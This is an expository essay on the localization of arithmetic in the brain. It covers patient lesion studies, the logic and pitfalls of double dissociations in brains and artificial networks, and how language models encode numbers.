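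MAR's lesion was in the lower part of the right parietal lobe. His case is evidence that parietal damage can impair knowledge of quantity, but we can learn little from it about which side matters more in a typical brain. MAR was left-handed, and he had Gerstmann's syndrome, which researchers usually associate with the left angular gyrus. Duricy and colleagues consider him "likely cross-lateralized", meaning that his right hemisphere probably did some of what the left does in most people.

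Gerstmann's syndrome is also a poor guide to which number ability a patient has lost. It does not reliably indicate a damaged quantity system. MAR and LEC both had the syndrome and trouble with magnitude, but five of the 27 patients in Duricy and colleagues' review had the syndrome, and of those five only LEC had impaired approximation. *Single-digit arithmetic processing* (Mihulowicz, Willmes and colleagues, 2014) mentions another patient, who had the pure syndrome after a stroke beneath the left angular gyrus that spared the gyrus itself. Fibres for the four abilities that the syndrome impairs may run close together there, so that one small lesion can cut them all.

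### Twenty-seven left parietal lesions

Duricy and colleagues searched for single-case studies of number skills after parietal damage that included at least one image of the lesion. They found 27 cases with damage on the left and only two with damage on the right, MAR and an ambidextrous patient. They excluded both right-sided cases because it was uncertain which functions each hemisphere handled in these patients.

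They sorted each patient's tests into four domains:

- Approximation covers estimating quantities and choosing the larger of two, with digits or dots.
- Calculation covers all four operations, from single digits to fractions.
- Ordinality and cardinality covers counting, putting numbers in order and labelling positions on a number line.
- Transcoding means converting a number from one form to another, such as writing 42 on hearing "forty-two".

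A patient counted as impaired in a domain if any test in it showed an impairment.

The original papers contained pictures of the lesions but no scan files, so Duricy and colleagues estimated the centre and extent of each lesion by eye and drew a sphere at the matching place in a standard brain. They put a case in the intraparietal group only if the sphere overlapped a part of the left intraparietal sulcus that imaging studies had repeatedly linked to number, and the original paper named the sulcus as damaged. Eight cases met both conditions. The table shows how many of the patients tested were impaired.

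| Damage | Approximation impaired | Calculation impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Left intraparietal sulcus | 4 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Elsewhere in the left parietal lobe | 0 of 18 | 18 of 19 |

All four patients with impaired approximation were among the seven in the intraparietal group. Of the 12,650 ways to choose 4 patients out of 25, only 35 take all four from that group, so the probability of this result by chance is about 0.003. There was more calculation impairment among patients with damage outside the sulcus, but the probability of 0.017 was above the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were testing four domains.

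This is good evidence that the left intraparietal sulcus matters for magnitude, but three of the seven patients with damage there approximated normally. Lesion size doesn't explain why, because their spheres measured 20 to 26 millimetres, while those of the four impaired patients measured 12 to 22. Duricy and colleagues suggest that the right sulcus may have compensated. The link may also be weaker than it appears in the table. In the comparison group, 14 of the 19 cases met one of the two conditions for damage to the sulcus, and if some of them did have such damage, more people than the table shows could still approximate despite it.

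The review is less useful for locating arithmetic facts, because its calculation domain combines multiplication with all other calculation. LEC counts as impaired in calculation although her multiplication was normal. The review also doesn't show a double dissociation between calculation and approximation, since seventeen patients had impaired calculation and intact approximation but none had the reverse. The way researchers find patients could explain this. Patients usually get a fuller test of number skills because they have trouble with arithmetic, so someone who had lost only the sense of magnitude might never see a specialist.

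In a more tentative analysis of where the lesions centred, damage around the left angular gyrus was associated with impaired transcoding. The result for calculation was the weakest of the four, and its cluster lay further forward in the lower parietal lobe. These findings don't support the idea that the angular gyrus stores arithmetic facts, but they don't contradict the standard map either, because the calculation tests were so mixed.

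### Lesions mapped across groups

Single-case studies concentrate on patients with striking deficits. Group lesion mapping avoids this by testing every suitable patient a hospital admits. For each small cube of brain tissue, called a voxel, researchers compare the patients whose lesion includes it with those whose lesion does not. The map shows the voxels where damage reliably goes with a deficit.

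Mihulowicz and colleagues tested 45 people within two weeks of a stroke, 21 with damage on the left and 24 on the right. They found significant links between deficits and damage at specific locations only in the left-sided group. Most of these locations were in white matter, the fibres that connect regions of cortex. Multiplication deficits went with damage to a long bundle of fibres that links the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. Addition deficits went with damage lower in the brain, including a different part of the same bundle. Subtraction deficits went with damage to the insula, a buried fold of cortex, and to fibres beneath it.

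Two patients in this group form a double dissociation between operations. Patient L01 multiplied normally, but the testers stopped both the addition and subtraction tests after five consecutive failures. Patient L13 was impaired at both multiplication and subtraction, but significantly more at multiplication. The left-sided strokes in the study had largely spared the angular gyrus and the intraparietal sulcus. If each ability depended only on its own patch of cortex, as in a strict reading of the standard map, neither patient should have had a deficit.

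Mihulowicz and her coauthors interpret the multiplication and addition results as support for Dehaene and Cohen's two routes, because multiplication depended on a direct connection to language areas and addition partly on a connection through the parietal lobe. The subtraction result fits less well, because an earlier imaging study had linked the fibres beneath the insula to easy sums that people recall, whereas subtraction should depend on quantity. The evidence is also limited, because only two patients in the left-sided group had a multiplication deficit and the software could not test whether the locations for the three operations differed reliably.

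Smaczny, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Disconnection in a left-hemispheric temporo-parietal network impairs multiplication fact retrieval*, added 28 patients to the same 45 and looked at severed connections. They laid each patient's lesion over an atlas of fibre pathways in healthy brains and estimated the share of fibres through each voxel that the lesion had cut. They related this share to the patient's score on 36 multiplication facts, counting any answer that took longer than ten seconds as wrong.

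Of the 38 patients with left-sided damage, 10 scored below the normal cut-off. Low scores were associated with disconnection in a single cluster of white matter between the left angular gyrus and the upper temporal lobe, a language area. But no voxel remained significant when the researchers left out one man with aphasia, who scored zero. He could not give the answers to multiplication problems aloud or in writing, and he also failed when he only had to pick the right answer from four, so his problem was not just with speaking.

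A second analysis estimated the damage to direct connections between pairs of regions. With all 73 patients included, damage to 41 connections was significantly linked to multiplication. Without the man who scored zero, there were five such connections, all between the left thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the left lower parietal lobe. Two of the five ended in the angular gyrus. The link to connections between the thalamus and the lower parietal lobe is therefore the most robust finding, more so than the better-known but fragile one about the angular gyrus and language areas.

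The study also cannot establish that these disconnections harm multiplication alone. Of the 73 patients, 67 made at most two errors in addition and subtraction, so scores varied too little to map either operation. Klein and Knops (2023), in *The two-network framework of number processing*, treat the near-perfect scores as evidence for separate networks, one in the left hemisphere for facts and one in both hemispheres for magnitude. In their view, a stroke on one side should usually spare magnitude because the other hemisphere can take over. They point out that ten seconds is ample time for this. An accuracy test could therefore easily miss a weakened sense of magnitude.

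Both halves of this account, on magnitude and on facts, have exceptions. LEC was severely impaired at magnitude after bleeding only on the left side, and the other three patients with impaired approximation in Duricy and colleagues' review also had left parietal damage, each reported in a single-case study. In the 2023 study, five of the 35 patients with right-sided strokes scored below the cut-off for multiplication, although Klein and Knops describe multiplication as spared in that group.

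### What does the left angular gyrus do?

The original view is that the left angular gyrus stores memorized facts or at least gives access to them. The best evidence for a direct role comes from magnetic stimulation, in which pulses through the skull briefly disturb a patch of cortex. Klein and Knops describe an experiment by Fresnoza and colleagues in which inhibitory stimulation over the angular gyrus harmed performance on simple multiplication and subtraction problems but not on harder ones. This suggests that the region helps with problems simple enough to answer from memory, whatever the operation.

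The evidence from scans is hard to interpret. In *Categorical and continuous*, a 2010 imaging study of two-digit addition, the left angular gyrus appeared more active during easier problems because its activity dropped less below baseline. The region may have responded to how easy the problems were rather than to the recall of a fact. Its activity also changes when people learn material unrelated to numbers.

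In 2016 Bloechle and colleagues scanned people before and after they practised hard multiplications. Smaczny and colleagues report that, after training, the left angular gyrus responded more to practised problems than to unpractised ones. Researchers had taken this common finding as a sign that people had stored the answers. But if someone stores the answer to 17 × 6 during training, activity for that problem should be higher afterwards than before. Bloechle and colleagues found no difference between the two.

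One proposal is that the angular gyrus works as a "circuit breaker", helping to determine whether a person answers from memory or switches to calculation. *Individual Differences in Math Ability Determine Neurocognitive Processing of Arithmetic Complexity* (2019) describes the finding behind this proposal in terms of attention, with the region responding when a person meets a problem they have learned. It also cites evidence for the older view, since angular gyrus activity drops less during multiplication in people who are better at mathematics. Finding no change between two scanning sessions is also weaker evidence than a clear change would have been.

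Patient FS, described by van Harskamp and Cipolotti in 2001, could still multiply after damage that included part of the left angular gyrus. This is harder for the storage view to explain than for the circuit-breaker account. If multiplication facts are stored elsewhere, perhaps in the temporal lobe, FS could recall them and had no need to switch to calculation. Mihulowicz and colleagues discount the case because FS also had dementia and a shrunken brain, but extra damage cannot explain why an ability survived. A better objection is that the undamaged part of the gyrus might have been enough for multiplication.

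On the same account, most of the stroke patients who failed at multiplication had aphasia, which could have blocked recall, and the disconnected angular gyrus then kept them from switching to calculation. This is possible, but nobody recorded how these patients tried to solve the problems. The stimulation experiment is also some evidence against the idea that the angular gyrus matters only after recall has failed, because the problems it disrupted were the easy ones. That result conflicts less with the account if the angular gyrus has to recognize a problem as familiar before recall can begin.

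A third proposal is that the connections of the angular gyrus matter as much as the gyrus itself. Klein, Moeller and Willmes (2013), in *A neural disconnection hypothesis on impaired numerical processing*, used it to explain one patient's severe multiplication deficit. The patient's stroke had damaged the basal ganglia, deep in the left hemisphere, but not the angular gyrus. Re-examination showed that the lesion had also cut fibres between the gyrus and the frontal lobe. BOO's deep lesion may have had the same effect. Damage to the basal ganglia could still matter independently, and Mihulowicz and colleagues accept that it may have contributed to the deficit in Klein and colleagues' patient.

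Disconnection explains why patients with an intact angular gyrus can lose arithmetic facts, but it doesn't decide between the other two proposals, because cutting the fibres would block access to a store or disable a switch equally well. The case of ATH shows how little we can conclude from a single lesion, because Smaczny and colleagues cite the paper about her both as support for the role of the angular gyrus and as an example of lost multiplication with the gyrus preserved. The group studies aren't independent tests of the disconnection idea either. Elise Klein took part in both of them and in the 2013 proposal, and the larger study reused the smaller one's patients.

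### Learning facts and recalling them

Arithmetic facts might also depend on different regions at different times. The hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, helps people form new memories. According to *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* (2021), it is active when children retrieve facts, while activity in the angular gyrus rises less consistently in children than in adults. Bloechle and colleagues also found more hippocampal activity when adults moved from calculating answers to remembering them.

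Klein and Knops argue that the hippocampus links a problem to its answer only while a person is learning the fact, and that other parts of the cortex take over once the fact is secure. If they are right, a stroke that damages the connections of the hippocampus should have little effect on facts learned in childhood but should make lost facts hard to relearn.

Smaczny, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic fact retrieval deficits in chronic stroke*, found a pattern that fits this prediction. They studied 92 people at least six months after a left-sided stroke and had multiplication scores for 86 of them. All 92 had been through rehabilitation that included arithmetic drill. After allowing for lesion size and the ability to read numbers, they linked low scores to lost connections between the left hippocampus or its surroundings and the frontal and right parietal lobes. They did not find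 the link with the angular gyrus and language areas seen in the recent strokes.

The researchers conclude that patients whose multiplication deficit lasts for months or years have often failed to relearn multiplication facts. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured what the patients knew at the end and not how much they had learned during rehabilitation. Comparing the two groups is also risky because they consisted of different people with different lesions. The earlier analysis of connections between brain regions excluded any connection that fewer than 15 patients had lost, so it could have missed a role for the hippocampus if few of those strokes had affected its connections.

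### What can "localized" mean?

If cutting a connection can have the same effect as destroying a region, a lesion map shows where damage disrupts an ability, which may be some distance from where the brain carries it out. This matters most in white matter, where fibres from wide areas of cortex converge in narrow bundles, so a small stroke in one bundle can disconnect more cortex than a larger stroke at the surface destroys.

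The same problem affects the better-supported link between the intraparietal sulcus and magnitude. Duricy and colleagues' spheres were up to 30 millimetres across, large enough to include both cortex and the fibres beneath it. Their result shows that damage in and around the left sulcus can impair approximation, but not whether the impairment comes from losing the sulcus or its connections.

To separate the effects of cortical damage from those of fibre damage, researchers would need some patients with only the first and others with only the second, but strokes rarely damage just one. It would also help to measure each patient's own fibres, because the two disconnection studies by Smaczny and colleagues estimated the losses from an atlas of healthy brains. For now, magnitude processing can reasonably be called "localized" if that means damage around the intraparietal sulcus is especially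 likely to impair it. For arithmetic facts, the evidence supports a looser claim, that quick recall depends on a mostly left-sided network that damage can interrupt at several points. The angular gyrus is probably part of that network, but nobody has shown that it stores multiplication facts.

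## What does a double dissociation prove about a brain or a network?

A double dissociation can rule out the simple theory that both tasks depend on a single resource and damage only reduces how much of it is left. It does not prove that a brain or a network has a separate module for each task, meaning a part that does that task largely on its own.

Hans-Lukas Teuber defined the double dissociation in 1955 to answer a question about places in the brain. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may be specifically visual, or they may serve both senses, with sight more vulnerable to damage. Teuber therefore looked for damage somewhere else that impaired touch and spared sight, and he regarded such a pair as conclusive proof. Davies reports that Lawrence Weiskrantz disagreed in 1968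 because the conclusion does not follow logically. Weiskrantz later called the argument pragmatic, "but no less valuable for that".

In 1988 Tim Shallice examined double dissociation as an argument about components of the mind rather than places in the brain. On this reading, a double dissociation suggests that each of the two tasks needs some component that the other needs less or not at all. Shallice also worked out many ways this inference can fail, and complained that researchers had begun to treat it almost as a rule of logic.

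### Harder tasks fail first

A single dissociation may show only that one task is harder than the other. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact. His example was a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are more demanding, so this pattern does not show that the brain has separate systems for the two.

Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that destroying more than 15 percent of a rat's cortex, in any part, disrupted its habit of running a complex maze. The habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of up to 50 percent. A rat that had lost 30 percent would therefore fail the complex maze and manage the simpler one, although neither habit depended on a particular part of the cortex.

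Artificial networks can behave similarly. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to repeat English words, then disabled one unit at a time to produce 128 damaged versions. They wanted to test whether the network had developed separate routes for familiar and new words, as many researchers think people have, in which case some versions should have done worse on real words and others on invented ones. Every version that showed a difference did worse on invented words. The undamaged network had repeated every real word correctly but only 97.25 percent of the invented ones, so the damage may just have added to the difficulty of a task that was already harder.

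### One shared resource

Two patients with opposite single dissociations are better evidence, but even they may differ only in how much damage they have. Suppose that multiplication and number bisection both depend on one resource, such as the number of working neurons in a region. Let r be the share that survives, and let M(r) and B(r) be the two scores. Neither score falls when r rises, but bisection tolerates mild damage better and then collapses. Here are some invented scores:

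| Resource left | Multiplication | Number bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 40% | 40% | 15% |

The patient with 80 percent of the resource left is better at bisection, and the patient with 40 percent left is better at multiplication. This meets the looser definition of a double dissociation, even though both patients have damage to the same resource.

The patient with more of the resource left does at least as well on both tasks, whatever the shapes of the two curves. If r₁ ≥ r₂, then M(r₁) ≥ M(r₂) and B(r₁) ≥ B(r₂), so two patients who differ only in their level of damage cannot have one ahead on multiplication and the other ahead on bisection.

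The invented patients P and Q from the opening section do show a crossed pattern. Q scored 94 percent on multiplication and P only 35, which implies that Q has more of the resource left. But P scored 97 percent on choosing the larger number and Q only 60, which implies the opposite. These can't both be true, so a single resource of this kind cannot explain both patients' scores. Davies concludes from Shallice's analysis that this comparison between patients matters more than whether each patient's better score is normal. Among real patients, BRI and LEC show a clear crossed pattern on multiplication and dot comparison.

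The argument assumes that more of the resource never lowers a score. That may be false, since a person who becomes more cautious may make fewer errors but answer more slowly. If one score rises with the resource and the other falls, a single process can produce a crossed pattern. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, therefore proposed a stricter test called reversed association. It requires one pair of cases in which both scores rise and another in which one rises while the other falls. Patients P and Q supply the second pair. A third patient who scores 50 percent on multiplication and 52 on comparison would supply the first, because Q scores higher on both. A single process cannot produce both pairs if its effect on each score never changes direction. The extra case is easy to find in practice, because severe enough damage lowers nearly every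 score.

### Two resources are not two modules

Ruling out a single resource still leaves many possibilities besides a pair of modules. Suppose that a system has two parts, a and b, each with a value of 100 before damage, and that both contribute to both tasks:

multiplication = 0.8a + 0.2b

magnitude judgment = 0.2a + 0.8b

Halving part a reduces the multiplication score to 60 and the magnitude judgment score to 90. Halving part b reduces multiplication to 90 and magnitude judgment to 60. This is a crossed double dissociation, even though both parts contribute to both tasks. A researcher who called part a "the multiplication module" would overlook its contribution to magnitude judgment.

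A system can produce a double dissociation even without distinct parts. Shallice pointed out that one patient may have a blind spot 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field and another at 15 degrees. Each sees normally where the other is blind, but it would make little sense to treat the cells for the two positions as separate systems, because they lie in neighbouring areas of one continuous map.

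A reversed association can occur without two processes that can vary independently, contrary to what Dunn and Kirsner held. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, give a counterexample in which one process, p, completely determines another, which equals −p². Let the score on one task be the sum of the two, p − p², and the score on the other be p, so that p alone determines both scores. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, both scores rise, the first from 0.16 to 0.25. As p rises further to 0.9, the second score keeps rising but the first falls to 0.09, which reverses the association.

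Neuropsychologists can learn from a double dissociation without treating it as proof. Davies argues that they use it as other scientists use evidence, to judge which of several theories best explains the results. His example is KF, a patient who could repeat only the first of two digits but formed new long-term memories normally. The dominant theory of the 1960s held that all new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so Shallice at first called such a patient "theoretically impossible".

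The case of KF shows that a single dissociation can be strong evidence against a theory when the patient keeps an ability that the theory predicts he should have lost. MAR's case would have been similarly strong evidence against McCloskey's model if he had completely lost his understanding of magnitude.

### One architecture before damage, fewer parts after

To learn about the normal mind from patients, researchers also need two assumptions that Alfonso Caramazza made explicit in 1986. Universality means that healthy people share the same mental architecture, although some may use it more efficiently. Subtractivity, which Caramazza called transparency, means that damage can remove or weaken components but cannot create new ones.

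Assuming universality is risky for arithmetic because people learn arithmetic in different ways. One patient may have memorized easy subtractions at school while another always counted, so the same lesion could affect them differently. MAR's unusual brain organization is less of a problem, because universality concerns which components people have, not where those components are in the brain.

Even a small difference in how two systems learned can look like a difference in their components. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, trained networks of the same design on two kinds of sequence, some with a learning rate of 0.15 and others with a rate of 0.4. They plotted performance on one kind of sequence against performance on the other as training went on. If a single process were responsible, all the points should have fallen on one rising curve. The points fell on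 two curves, although the networks differed only in how fast they learned.

Subtractivity allows for some recovery, because a patient who works out a forgotten product uses surviving components in a new way, without needing new components. But after months of rehabilitation, it is hard to know how far the patient's brain has reorganized.

Language models with fixed weights meet both assumptions better than patients do. An experimenter can make two copies of one model and ablate a different part of each. The copies were identical before the damage, although another model trained on the same text might be organized differently. Neither copy can relearn anything afterwards, so subtractivity holds too.

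But freezing the weights does not keep the undamaged parts working as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticized neuropsychologists for assuming that undamaged parts of the brain keep working as before, which she called the locality assumption. If the parts of the brain constantly influence one another, damage to one changes what the others do. She reinterpreted selective deficits in knowledge of living things, disengaging visual attention and consciously recognizing faces, and argued that in each case dropping the assumption led to a more plausible account of the normal mind.

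*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) replied that many neuropsychologists already agreed about this, and that one can give up locality without accepting that the brain spreads every piece of information over many units. This is a reasonable limit on Farah's conclusion, but her warning still holds. In an ablated language model, later layers may partly repair the loss, or they may fail because they receive values that never occurred in training.

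### Networks that dissociate without modules

Shallice wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet suggested that two lesions in a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation. Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) presented a network in which two lesions seemed to produce one.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a network simulation of two patients' reading disorders. CAV could read 55 percent of abstract words but only 36 percent of concrete ones, while PW could read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones. The network learned to turn the spelling of 40 words into their meanings and then into their sounds. It represented meaning with 98 features, and concrete words had more of them than abstract words. A group of "clean-up" units helped it settle on the exact meaning. Cutting connections on the way from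 spelling to meaning mostly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly impaired concrete ones. The network had no module for either type of word, but concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because they had more features to get right.

This result reproduces the case of parts a and b in a working network. Bullinaria accepts it but argues that the dispute is largely about the word "module", since the two lesion sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. This argument is good support for the modest inference that the tasks depend on different parts to different degrees, but it does not show that each task has its own part.

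According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024), Plaut also found that random damage at either site could occasionally produce either deficit, which is harder to answer in the same way. Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network with no hidden layer between spelling and meaning. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and cut between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. Damage between spelling and meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but some networks showed the reverse at every level of damage. Damage to connections among the meaning units harmed only concrete words disproportionately.

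Their standard for a dissociation was lenient. A network counted as impaired on one type of word if its average output was even slightly further from the correct meanings for that type than for the other. The results are therefore evidence that random damage can impair either type more than the other, but weaker evidence that it can produce a pair as extreme as CAV and PW.

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, looked at how far random damage alone can separate two abilities. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses, both regular (house, houses) and irregular (mouse, mice). They then damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3 percent of its connections. Some lesions left irregular nouns nearly intact and badly impaired regular verbs, while others of the same size did the reverse. Most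 lesions had unremarkable effects on both. Juola and Plunkett concluded that the apparent double dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. Some lesions even raised a score above that of the undamaged network, so damage does not always act like the loss of a resource.

The test probably exaggerated the spread. It included only 26 irregular nouns, and the undamaged network got 20 of them right. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of that baseline, so one noun changed a score by five points. They also deliberately lesioned the network early in training, when it still made many errors and was likely to be most sensitive to damage.

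A double dissociation may also depend on a network's size. In a small network, one unit may contribute so much to an answer that it effectively acts as a module. Bullinaria reports that when he and Nick Chater used larger networks, in which each unit contributed little, double dissociations repeatedly became single ones. To get this result, they sometimes needed tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required. Language models are much larger than these networks, but one could still behave like a small network on a number task if a few heads or neurons carry most of the information about the number.

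Bullinaria found an exception when irregular items were common and regular ones rare. Damage spread over the whole network could then produce a strong double dissociation without any modules. Networks learn regular items more easily than irregular ones, and frequent items more easily than rare ones. What they learn best usually survives damage longest, but which items failed first also depended on whether he removed units or connections. Multiplication facts resemble common irregular items, since they appear often in text and no simple pattern links 7 × 8 to 56. Choosing the larger number follows one rule for every pair, including pairs that rarely appear in text. Two different kinds of general damage might therefore impair multiplication facts and magnitude comparison separately, even if a single set of connections handled both.

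### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion methods on a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and disabled its transistors one at a time. After each lesion, they checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

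Removing any one of 1,565 of the chip's 3,510 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, and some of these transistors were necessary for a single game. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would make a perfect double dissociation, with no measurement error or recovery. But the chip has no part specifically for Donkey Kong, because its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that the games use differently.

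Here too, the modest inference is correct, because one game needed a transistor that the other did not. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor is specialized for that game. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, because each game combines many. Multiplication and number comparison are much narrower tasks than a video game, but they also combine several steps, such as reading the digits and producing an answer.

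*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* concluded from lesions to a simple electrical system that, even when a system consists of modules, double dissociations typically do not reveal what those modules are.

### The extremes among a thousand lesions

Juola and Plunkett could find striking pairs because they had 1,065 lesions to choose from. A short calculation shows how much this matters.

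Suppose that random damage affects two scores, each with a standard deviation of 10 points across lesions. The scores have a correlation of 0.9, because a lesion that badly harms one ability usually harms the other. The variance of the difference between them is

10² + 10² − 2 × 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 20

so the standard deviation of the difference is √20, or about 4.5 points. Among 1,000 values from a normal distribution, the largest lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The most lopsided lesions will therefore have gaps of about 14 points in each direction. An experimenter who reported only those two would have a double dissociation, although no lesion had a special target.

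Random lesions often pass the crossed-pattern test. Under the same assumptions, the two extreme lesions will cross about seven times in ten, each leaving the model better at one task than the other does. A crossed pattern rules out a single shared resource, but random lesions can still produce one because they differ in which connections they cut as well as in how much harm they do. The gap may also be perfectly repeatable, because the same lesion to the same frozen model gives the same answers each time. Testing the lesioned models on new problems would show whether the gap depended on the choice of problems, but not whether either lesion had hit anything specific to facts or magnitude.

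The expected gap depends heavily on the correlation. Bates and colleagues found correlations between 0.21 and 0.84 in four pairs of clinical tests given to large groups of patients. With the same spread of 10 points, the largest gaps among 1,000 lesions would be about 41 points at a correlation of 0.21 and 18 points at 0.84. A 20-point gap would be unremarkable at the lower correlation and very unusual at the higher one.

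The number of lesions matters less. At a correlation of 0.9, the extremes reach about 11 points among 100 lesions and 17 among 10,000.

Published patients were selected in a similar way, but nobody knows how many they were selected from. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a neuropsychologist who collects 100 computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few with a specific fault in the video display. Similarly, neurologists write up the patient who forgets the times table but compares numbers perfectly, and seldom write up the many who are moderately bad at both.

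The gaps in the best-known cases are much larger than 14 points. BRI's error rates on multiplication and subtraction differed by 61 points, but patients also vary more than the lesions in this example. If each score had a standard deviation of 25 points and the correlation were 0.5, the calculation would give extreme gaps of about 80 points among 1,000 patients, although the 0–100 range of scores would limit this in practice. Whether selection could explain a gap like BRI's therefore depends on the assumptions. Selection is a weaker explanation for her good performance on several magnitude tasks that the triple-code model had specified in advance. Group studies like that of Mihulowicz and colleagues avoid much of the selection problem.

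Searches through language models can have the same flaw on a larger scale. A researcher may ablate 1,000 attention heads and then describe only the one that most harms multiplication and the one that most harms comparison. Those two heads will look specialized even if no head is. The researcher can prevent this by reporting the whole distribution of results, as Dager and colleagues did with their 128 damaged networks, or by predicting which heads matter before ablating any.

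### Testing a single case

Before comparing two patients, researchers need to know whether each one really has a dissociation. If they count any score in the lowest few percent as impaired, a patient who scores just below the cut-off on one task and just above it on another will appear to have a dissociation. John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and a colleague therefore proposed in 2003 that the difference between the patient's two scores must also be statistically significant.

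Their method compares the patient's difference with the differences found in a small group of healthy people. The researcher first converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the healthy average. A simple version of the test, which Crawford, Garthwaite and another colleague published in 1998, is

t = (z₁ − z₂) / √((2 − 2r)(n + 1)/n)

where n is the number of healthy people and r is the correlation between their scores on the two tasks. The factor (n + 1)/n allows for the uncertainty that comes from having so few of them.

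Suppose a patient scores 4 standard deviations below the average of 20 healthy people on multiplication and 1 below on comparison. If the healthy people's scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.6, t for the difference is about 3.3 and clearly significant. If the scores are uncorrelated, t is about 2.1 and just misses the usual threshold. Crawford and Garthwaite published an improved version of this test in 2005, the Revised Standardized Difference Test.

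Easy number tasks cause problems for this method. If healthy people score 99 percent on comparison with a standard deviation of 1 point, a patient who scores 94 percent is 5 standard deviations below average after only a few mistakes. And when nearly everyone gets everything right, the scores vary too little to show how strongly the two abilities are correlated. For these reasons, Bates and colleagues recommend comparing a patient with a large group of other patients at risk of the same deficits. They found that researchers who ignore the correlation between two tests can miss many real dissociations, especially when the tests are closely related.

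An undamaged language model is a single case, with no healthy population to compare it with. The nearest equivalent is a large set of random-lesion controls, which show how much the two task scores differ by chance. If the experimenter chose a component in advance and ablating it produces a larger gap between the scores than 999 out of 1,000 random lesions, that is strong evidence that the component matters more for one task. The same gap is about what chance would produce if the experimenter tested 1,000 components and picked the one with the largest gap.

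## How do language models represent numbers?

An experimenter has to know how a model represents numbers before choosing what to ablate. Researchers have described four main kinds of number code: a separate code for each digit, repeating codes that work like clock dials, a compressed number line, and neurons that respond to patterns such as "the result is between 150 and 180". The number line looks most like a human sense of magnitude. People seem to store an arithmetic fact such as 7 × 8 = 56 as a single item, but none of the four codes clearly does this.

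Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), because outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of the leading commercial ones.

### Separate digits

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, reads every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token, so its input doesn't separate the digits. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) nevertheless found that it tended to get individual digits wrong in long sums. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831, although 831 is closer.

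They then trained probes on the model's activations. A probe is a small separate model that tries to predict some property, here a digit, from the activations of another. These probes assumed that the ten possible values of a digit d lie evenly around a circle:

d → (cos 36d°, sin 36d°)

Probes that used one circle for each decimal place recovered every digit of about 91 percent of the numbers outside their training data. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1 percent of the time.

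Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses these circles by turning one of them halfway round. The tens digit of 375, for example, is 7, which lies at 252°. Half a turn moves it to 72°, the position of 2, so the model should now treat the number as 325. On problems like "375 + 0 =", the model then gave exactly the intended number 10 percent of the time when they changed the tens digit, and 15 percent when they changed the hundreds or units digit. It came close about half the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but the model must also carry information about the number in some other form or place.

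### Clock dials and helices

In a repeating code, numbers a fixed distance apart, such as all the even numbers, have similar activations. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such codes in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, after training it further on addition. They treated the model's scores for possible answers as a sum of waves along the number line. The period of a wave is the distance from one peak to the next.

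A language model can compute 15 + 93 by adding together waves that raise or lower the score of each possible answer. A fast wave with a period of 10 can raise the scores of 98, 108, 118 and every other number ending in 8, while a slow wave with a period of 520 raises the scores of all the numbers around 108. Neither wave identifies the answer alone, but a few waves together peak at 108. The slow waves supply the answer's rough size and the fast ones its last digit, and removing one kind causes different errors from removing the other. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition alone, starting from random values, the fast waves did not appear, so the original model had evidently learned them from ordinary text.

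Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a straight line. They approximated the activation for a number a with nine values: a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of four periods T:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, these values trace a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For 15 + 93, the angles on the dial with a period of 10 are 180° and 108°, which add up to 288°, the position of 8. On the dial with a period of 100, the angles are 54° and 334.8°, which add up to 388.8°. This is the same as 28.8°, also the position of 8. The numbers 8 and 108 share a position on both dials but have different positions on the straight line.

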